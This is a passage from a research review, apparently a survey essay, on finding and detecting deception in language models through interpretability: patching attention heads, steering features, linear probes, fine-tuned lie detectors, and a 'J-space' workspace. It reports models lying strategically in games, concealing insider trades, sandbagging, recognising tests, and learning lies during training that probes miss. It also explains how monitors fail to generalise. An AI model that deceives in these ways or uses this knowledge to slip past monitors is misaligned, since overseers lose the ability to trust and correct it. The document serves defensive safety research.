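For each juncture, the researchers paired the deceptive sentence with an honest one the model had produced from the same starting text. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence but replaced the activations of some attention heads with those from the honest sentence. If those heads help produce the deception, the deceptive sentence should become less likely.

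Researchers used attribution patching to rank the heads in Bluff. They then patched the top 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, stopping at the first set that at least halved the typical probability of each token in the deceptive sentence. The sets they found contained less than a tenth of the heads, which would be 78 in Qwen-7B and 154 in GPT-OSS-20B. The sizes are rough because the search doubled the number of heads at each step, so a set of 128 means only that the top 64 were too few.

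The researchers then patched the same heads in the other games, without choosing new ones. The table gives the average reduction in the probability of each token of the deceptive sentence:

| Model | Heads patched | Selected heads | Random heads in the same layers | Selected heads, activations from unrelated deceptive sentences | Selected heads, pushed towards deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
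| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 32 of 784 | 52.8% | 12.8% | 18.7% | 10.8% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 64 of 1,920 | 48.2% | 10.4% | 20.6% | 6.6% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 8 of 1,024 | 30.7% | 4.7% | 21.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 128 of 1,536 | 77.3% | 31.4% | 69.1% | 50.6% |

In all four models, the heads selected in Bluff had a much larger effect in the other games than random heads from the same layers. A bag of rules that apply only to Bluff would not produce this result. The shared heads also can't depend on particular words, since the vocabulary at the junctures differs widely between games. Words about lying are common in Bluff, while words about risk and commissions are common in the investment game.

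The controls in the last two columns test whether the honest activations matter or whether any replacement would have the same effect. In the two Qwen models, the honest activations matter a lot. The evidence is weaker for Llama-8B, where activations from unrelated deceptive sentences had about two-thirds of the effect of honest ones. In GPT-OSS-20B, those unrelated activations had nearly the same effect as honest ones, and even pushing the heads towards deception made the deceptive sentence much less likely. Most of the effect in this model may therefore come from disturbing sensitive heads.

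The measure is also very sensitive. If patching halves the probability of each token in a 15-token sentence, the whole sentence becomes about 33,000 times less likely. But the model could still deceive in different words. Testing a second deceptive sentence from the same starting text would show whether the honest activations suppress deception or only favor a different sentence, but the controls don't include this test.

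Steering gives more direct evidence because it measures what the model does. For the 32 heads in Qwen-7B, the researchers computed the average difference between honest and deceptive activations. They added this difference for 50 tokens as the model wrote, starting just before a juncture. The rate of deception fell in every game, and the average fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. The test used ten starting texts per game, all chosen because they usually led to deception. The researchers consider the reduction a lower bound because the model could return to deception once the steering stopped.

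So the heads influence deception in several games, but they don't control it. It is also unclear what else they do, because neither the probability of a deceptive sentence nor the rate of deception shows whether the model can still reason well, play honestly or explain a decision without them.

### Lies without active deception features

*The Secret Agenda* starts with features that already have labels. It adapts a party game in which most players belong to one team and a minority secretly belongs to another. The model plays the minority's leader and wins if the others elect it president. The prompt places the model in round six, where two players demand to know its team, and tells it to play "ruthlessly" to win. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

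All 38 models lied at least once. Grok 3 lied in two of ten trials, while the researchers report a rate of 100% for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, so these rates don't allow a reliable comparison between models. When the researchers changed the teams to snails and slugs, all six models they tested still lied at least once.

The researchers then examined Google's Gemma 2 with Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders whose features had been labeled automatically. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

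The labels may be misleading here, since a feature that fires on news stories about betrayal would not obviously fire when the model lies about being a snail. The exception resembles the result in Qwen3-4B, where the influential features were labeled as relating to secrecy and concealment rather than deception. A search that begins with the word "deception" could miss such features in both models.

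The researchers also steered more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B with labels about deception, lying, identity and related topics. They turned these features all the way down or up, but the model kept lying about its team. The same tool did work on simpler concepts, such as when adjusting a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lie, but the model's text became much less coherent.
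- Turning up a feature for linking words in formal declarations led to admissions that read like public apologies.
- Turning up a feature for people who fall for trickery made the model lie in response to prompts that it otherwise answered honestly.

If the cause of the lie is spread over many parts, adjusting features one at a time could easily miss it. The researchers also suggest that the features behind the lie may be so closely tied to playing the game that suppressing them damages both, which would explain the loss of coherence.

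A second experiment used all features together and ignored their labels. The researchers wrote 149 prompts in which a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a chance to trade on inside information. They compared the replies in which it made the trade with those in which it refused. The two kinds of reply formed separate clusters in plots of the feature activations, for both this model and one with eight billion parameters.

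The clusters separate illegal trades from refusals, not lies from honest answers, since a model can make an illegal trade and openly admit it. In the smaller model, four of the features that differed most between the groups had labels about quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. These features may reflect a reply's topic or differences in the wording of the prompts. The study concludes that unlabeled activations succeeded where labels failed, but it tested the two approaches on different tasks.

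### How compact the located sets are

The four searches used different units and measured different outcomes:

| | Forbidden fact | Hidden word | Five games | Secret team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-2-chat in three sizes | Qwen3-4B | Three R1-Distill models and GPT-OSS-20B | 38 in the game, with internal tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3 70B |
| Behavior | Avoiding a right answer that the prompt forbids | Withholding a word that the prompt says to hide | Misleading another player for gain | Lying about one's team to win |
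| Method | Patching contributions to the final sum | Steering transcoder features | Patching attention heads | Reading and steering labeled features |
| Located set | 35 of 1,057 components in the 7B model | 2 features | 8 to 128 heads, or 0.8 to 8.3% | None |
| Effect | As strong as the ban itself | All concealed words revealed | Token probabilities in the deceptive sentence fall by 31 to 77% in other games | Lying continues, with rare exceptions |
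| Main comparison | Patching all 1,057 components has the same effect | 45.8% for other pairs | 19 to 69% with unrelated deceptive activations | A feature for bananas does control mentions of bananas |
| Transfer | Similar set sizes in larger models | Not tested | From Bluff to the other games | No set to transfer |

A set of 32 or 35 components is compact, but it isn't a single part. In the forbidden-fact task, restoring the most important head undid only part of the California attack. Researchers can still list the members of such a set and intervene on all of them at once, as they can with the thousands of arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B.

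The numbers in the table still can't be compared directly. Wang and colleagues count each MLP as one component, although its thousands of neurons could implement many different rules. The sizes also depend on how the researchers chose each set. The 35 components match the full effect of the ban, while the search in Bluff stopped once the reduction reached 50%. A 90% threshold would probably have required more heads, and another set of the same size might have worked as well. In Qwen3-4B, the researchers chose the two features because they had the most outgoing connections, not because two was the smallest number that worked.

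### Which hypothesis the results favor

The experiments with forbidden and hidden words fit the hypothesis that deception relies on general abilities. Avoiding a word and keeping a secret are useful in honest conversations, and a model that hides a failed test might use the same components. But in both experiments the model conceals something because the prompt tells it to, so they provide no direct evidence about strategic deception. A better experiment would be to steer the two secrecy features in Qwen3-4B while it reports on failed tests. If its reports became more honest and it also began to reveal passwords, it would be using a general ability to hide both.

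Heads chosen in one of the five games also affect deception in the others, which favors a shared mechanism over separate rules. This evidence is strongest for the two Qwen models. But at every juncture the model also stops comparing options and settles on one, so the heads might play the same role when it chooses between two honest moves. Patching them at a sentence where it makes such an honest choice would show whether they are specific to deception or involved in decisions generally.

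The failed steering in Llama 3.3 70B is evidence against a shared mechanism that any one of the adjusted features controls. There could still be a shared mechanism that the labels miss or that involves many features at once. Suppressing three features together made the model lose coherence, which fits the idea that lying and playing the game depend on the same abilities, but strong steering can make a model incoherent for many other reasons.

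## Detecting deception from the combined activity of many parts

A monitor can detect deception without identifying the parts of the model that cause it. If many parts each add a little to the same direction in the residual stream when a model deceives, a probe on that direction measures their total, even if removing any one part would have no visible effect.

### Adding up weak signals

Since the residual stream $h$ is a sum of contributions $r_i$ from the network's parts, the score of a linear probe with weights $w$ is also a sum:

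$$w\cdot h = \sum_i w\cdot r_i.$$

Suppose 200 parts contribute to the score. Each part's contribution varies from case to case, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 1, and is 0.2 higher on average when the model deceives.

AUROC measures how well a score separates the two kinds of case. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value below 0.5 means that honest cases tend to get the higher scores. If the scores follow bell curves with the same spread,

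$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For a single part, $d$ is 0.2 and AUROC is 0.56, barely better than guessing. Adding up all 200 parts raises the difference to 40 but the standard deviation only to $\sqrt{200}$, or 14.1, because independent variations partly cancel out. This makes $d$ 2.83 and AUROC 0.98.

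Now suppose that only 10 of the 200 parts respond to deception in any one situation, and that different situations involve different parts. The sum over all 200 then differs by only 2, and AUROC falls to 0.54. Some of this loss occurs simply because fewer parts respond, since even a probe that reads exactly the right ten reaches only 0.67. The lower half of the table removes that disadvantage by making the ten parts respond more strongly:

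| Parts that respond to deception | Parts the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All 200, by 0.2 each | One | 0.56 |
| All 200, by 0.2 each | All 200 | 0.98 |
| 10, by 0.2 each | All 200 | 0.54 |
| 10, by 0.2 each | The right 10 | 0.67 |
| 10, by 0.89 each | The right 10 | 0.98 |
| 10, by 0.89 each | All 200 | 0.67 |
| 10, by 0.89 each | 10 from another situation | 0.50 |

A probe therefore loses little accuracy when deception is spread over many parts, but it can lose a lot when deception works differently from one situation to another. In the last row, a probe trained in the same situation it is tested in detects deception as well as in the other rows, but one trained in a different situation does no better than chance.

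The probe can also be trained on few examples. It still reaches about 0.92 when each of the 200 parts is weighted by the difference between its average activity in 50 honest cases and in 50 deceptive ones.

Real parts are unlikely to vary independently, though. A change of topic might affect many of them at once, and this shared variation doesn't cancel out in the sum. If every pair of the 200 parts had a correlation of 0.05, the sum would reach only 0.73.

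A probe with a high AUROC can also raise mostly false alarms when deception is rare. The probe with an AUROC of 0.98 catches 69% of deceptive replies when its threshold is set to flag 1% of honest ones. If one reply in 1,000 were deceptive, then among 100,000 replies the probe would catch 69 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 15 would be correct.

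### A probe trained on simple facts

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Each pair of training examples contains the same factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, but one example instructs the model to pretend to be an honest person and the other instructs it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply and train the probe to identify from the activations which instructions came before it.

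The probe's input excludes the last five tokens of the reply, so it ends at "The blue whale is the", before the words that make the statement true or false. The probe must therefore detect what the instructions changed in the model rather than the falsehood itself.

The probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 on scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. That is impressive for a probe trained on simple facts, and it suggests that pretending to be deceptive and hiding a trade share some signal. But the probe also flags fiction and role-play that deceive nobody, so the shared signal may reflect something broader than deception, such as saying things the model doesn't present as its own view.

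### Testing probes on other kinds of lies

Natarajan and colleagues used the same training method on Gemma 2 9B and tested the result on ten sets of honest and deceptive replies. The default probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. It scored 0.984 when the prompt told the model to convince the user of something false, 0.518 when the model underperformed on purpose, and 0.374 on a set in which the model contradicted known facts under pressure.

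They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. So they wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and looked for the best probe for each test set:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 |
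| The best single probe | 0.721 |
| The best probe for each test set | 0.797 |

The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results. They also ran a fairer test on artificial examples where they knew the kind of deception in advance. The matching probe beat the default for 12 of the 16 kinds but was among the top three probes for only eight.

Probes trained on part of a test set did far better, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. This fits the pattern in the lower half of the illustration, where deception is easy to detect in each situation but looks different in the next. The result could also arise because a probe trained on one set can learn whatever else distinguishes that set's deceptive replies, such as their topic or tone. Such a probe would fail to transfer even if the model deceived in the same way every time.

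The probes' scores suggest that the signals are partly shared. Across all test replies, the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. Six others, including those for bluffing and concealment, formed a looser group with an average correlation of 0.53, and the probe for counterfeiting matched none of the rest. All the probes learned from the same facts, which may have made their scores more alike but can't explain why they formed separate groups.

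A probe can also do worse than chance. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four kinds of lies from *Liars' Bench*, a collection that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025 to compare lie detectors. One type of probe reads the reply itself. Another reads the activations after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", to which the researchers have already filled in the answer "No". The table gives AUROCs for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model:

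| Lie | Reply probe, trained on other lies | Follow-up probe, trained on other lies | Follow-up probe, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of something false about the model, as told | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

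The last two columns use the same activations, so the difference between them comes from the training examples. For the hazardous questions, both probes trained on other data rank most lies below most honest replies. Kretschmar and colleagues had found the same reversal in Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.12. In the illustration, this would happen if the parts moved in the opposite direction in this situation.

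Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to plain fabrications. A simpler explanation is that the lies in this set resemble ordinary refusals of dangerous requests, which a probe may associate with honest, well-behaved replies. In either case, reversing the probe's score would not fix it, because it would then miss the lies it now detects.

Training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations never gave the best result either. If each kind of lie has its own signal, adding more kinds to the training data means one set of weights has to detect all of those signals, as with the probe that reads all 200 parts when only ten matter.

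Moustafa and colleagues also tested whether the signal lies along a single direction. They trained a classifier, erased the direction it used, trained another on what remained, and repeated this. On the lies that the probes could detect, AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82. They take this to mean that the representation is partly distributed. But the remaining directions could carry information about things that merely accompany these lies, so this is modest evidence about deception itself.

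Fine-tuned lie detectors have the same problem as linear probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had just lied. Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies it included, but the models reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors transferred best between similar lies. For example, training on cases where a model falsely denied that it could make ASCII art also helped to detect deliberately bad chess moves, since in both cases the model pretends to be incapable. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

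Their labels are uncertain, because about a quarter of them changed when another model reviewed the cases. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that there may sometimes be no deception to detect. In one of their settings, a model learns from earlier examples to pick the answer marked with a star, but gives a reason that doesn't mention the star. If the process that writes the reason has no access to the process that chose the answer, the omission isn't deceptive.

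Even a probe that detects deception in every setting may not be reading its cause. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that a direction that can be used to detect deception can't necessarily be used to control it. Such a probe can still serve as a monitor as long as the signal it reads and the deception keep occurring together, but it could fail if further training changes one and not the other.

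### Lies that a model learned in training

Many of these tests used prompts that instructed the model to lie or put it under pressure. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compared prompted lies with lies that a model had learned in training. Across 31 models with two billion to a trillion parameters, detection of prompted lies was better in more capable models.

The trained lies come from 13 fine-tuned versions of two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some, for example, use the user's gender in their answers but deny having that information. These models mention the hidden fact in their written reasoning and act on it in unfamiliar tasks. The evidence that they believe the opposite of what they say is therefore stronger than it was for most earlier models of this kind.

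Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest replies it passes. The median for detectors that don't read the reasoning was 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies. On trained lies, these detectors did much worse:

| Detector | Median balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.52 |
| Answers to unrelated questions after the reply | 0.50 |
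| A new probe that asks "did you lie?" | 0.65 |
| A model that reads the written reasoning | 0.82 |

The last detector has an unfair advantage, since the researchers built these models so that the truth would show in their reasoning. The new probe's result is the most informative. It worked well when Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to hide the user's gender, but failed when they trained the same behavior into a model. Because the kind of lie was the same, the difference must come from the fine-tuning. Training may have moved the signal to another direction, or it may have made the lie an automatic response that produces little signal, even though the model still represents the truth internally.

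Other fine-tuning experiments suggest a concentrated signal. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models also began to give hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a direction from one such model and used it to suppress misbehavior in others trained on different data. So a narrow change in training can act through one direction that affects many situations. But the misbehavior in these experiments is mostly open, so the direction may have nothing to do with concealment. Fine-tuning on a small, uniform set of examples also pushes a model the same way thousands of times, and the easiest way to fit them all may be to strengthen something general that the model already has. Ordinary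 training rewards different behavior in different situations over a much longer time, which gives separate habits more chance to form.

### A shared space for deliberate reasoning

A probe would be more likely to detect strategic deception if all of it had to pass through one place. Some neuroscientists think human reasoning has such a place. According to global workspace theory, many specialized processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space that all of them can access. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that Claude models have something with a similar function, but takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

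They looked for representations that a model could put into words. If a researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one layer, the final layer also changes, at that position and at later ones. The matrix of derivatives that describes this effect is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

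Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$ and then turns the result into token scores in the usual way. This gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later, across many contexts. $J_\ell$ is averaged over contexts because a representation could lead to a word in one text without being about that word. Each word has its own direction, and the J-space is the set of activations that can be made by combining a few of these directions.

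The words on the list are often in neither the prompt nor the output. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five and introspect, "halfway" and "done" appeared on the list as it counted. The model can also use the same representation for different tasks. Anthropic explains that once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent.

When the researchers suppressed the J-space, the model could still write fluently, understand its input and draw many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. J-space directions also connect to the model's weights more widely than other directions do, both in the layers that write to them and in those that read them. This is the favorable case for a probe, where many parts write to a common signal.

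Some of the contents relate directly to deception. Words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" appeared during safety tests even when the output didn't mention these ideas. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes showed that a model had recognized a test, and removing these representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise hadn't.

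It is plausible that strategic deception has to pass through the J-space and that deceptive habits don't. Fitting a lie to the occasion sounds like the kind of reasoning that a model does poorly when it can't use the J-space. A habit such as giving wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice needs no such reasoning. If this is right, a monitor of the J-space would miss many deceptive habits but catch deception that adapts to new circumstances.

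The experiments don't establish this division. One test would be to suppress the J-space both in a model with the Alice habit and in a model that deceives only when lying would benefit it. If the division is real, this should eliminate the strategic lies but leave the habit intact. But the loss of strategic lies would be hard to interpret if the model also became worse at honest planning. A plan practiced often enough in training might also become as automatic as the model's grammar.

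The contents of the workspace are also difficult to interpret. The word "trick" could appear because the model is planning a trick or because it is reading about one, and the lens also showed models recognizing others' attempts to manipulate them. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method captures the workspace only approximately. It identifies single-token concepts, although they describe extensions for longer phrases, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the model.

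Training can also change what appears in a model's J-space. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space. Removing those words undid most of the improvement, which is strong evidence that the contents of the J-space affect behavior. A developer who trains a model to give reassuring explanations may therefore alter the signal a monitor relies on, whether or not the training removes the deception.

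### Using interpretability as one layer among several

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made the general case against relying on such methods in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He was answering an argument he had once accepted, that a sufficiently capable model can fake its outputs but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes, so we can judge whether to trust it only by using interpretability. Nanda replies that this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than tests of behavior. He says that interpretability tools miss things, that researchers have no correct answers to check their explanations against, and that a capable model might learn to make its internal processes harder to read.

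Nanda's main difficulty is showing that a model has no deceptive mechanism, because a researcher who finds none may have missed one. Finding one would still teach the researcher something important. Nanda thinks that models contain some clean structure along with a long tail of odd heuristics and special cases. He guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but he isn't sure.

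He still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect layers of protection. Probes take little enough compute to run on every reply, and a suspicious score can trigger a check that takes more, such as having another model read the written reasoning. A layer is most useful if it fails on different cases from the others. Suppose the probe in the illustration misses 31% of deceptive replies and a second monitor misses 20%. Together they miss only about 6% if their failures are independent, but 20% if the probe catches only replies that the second monitor also catches.

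This calculation assumes that both monitors check every reply. If the second one checks only what the probe flags, the system catches only the lies that trigger both, which is 55% of them. Lowering the probe's threshold until it flags 10% of honest replies raises this to 75%, but the second monitor, which uses more compute, then has to check many more replies.

One reader of the essay, who works on methods for controlling untrusted models, thought that Nanda relied too much on models' written reasoning, which may not stay readable. Another pointed out that developers train a model's outputs to look friendly but don't usually train its internal processes this way, so the internal processes may be the more reliable source. Nanda agreed in principle.

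A third reader suggested a way around the problem of proving a negative. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% where deception might hide. Someone else replied that existing explanations cover closer to 20 to 50% of the small parts they address. Nanda added an objection that applies directly to bags of heuristics. Even the understood 99.9% would include a very long list of small rules, and he doesn't know what might emerge from combining many things that make sense individually.

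In another exchange, a reader described Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe-based detector as 95 to 99% accurate and asked whether such methods could become highly reliable. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar cases in new generations of models, though they might do so in a well-studied area on a well-studied model. The later results on trained lies support his doubt.

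One optimistic reader argued that this much reliability may be unnecessary, because if models help align their successors, researchers only need to know whether deception is rising or falling from one generation to the next. A trend is easier to measure than the absence of deception, but the measurements have to be comparable across models. If a probe's average score falls after a round of training, the new model may deceive less, or it may deceive in a way the probe no longer detects.
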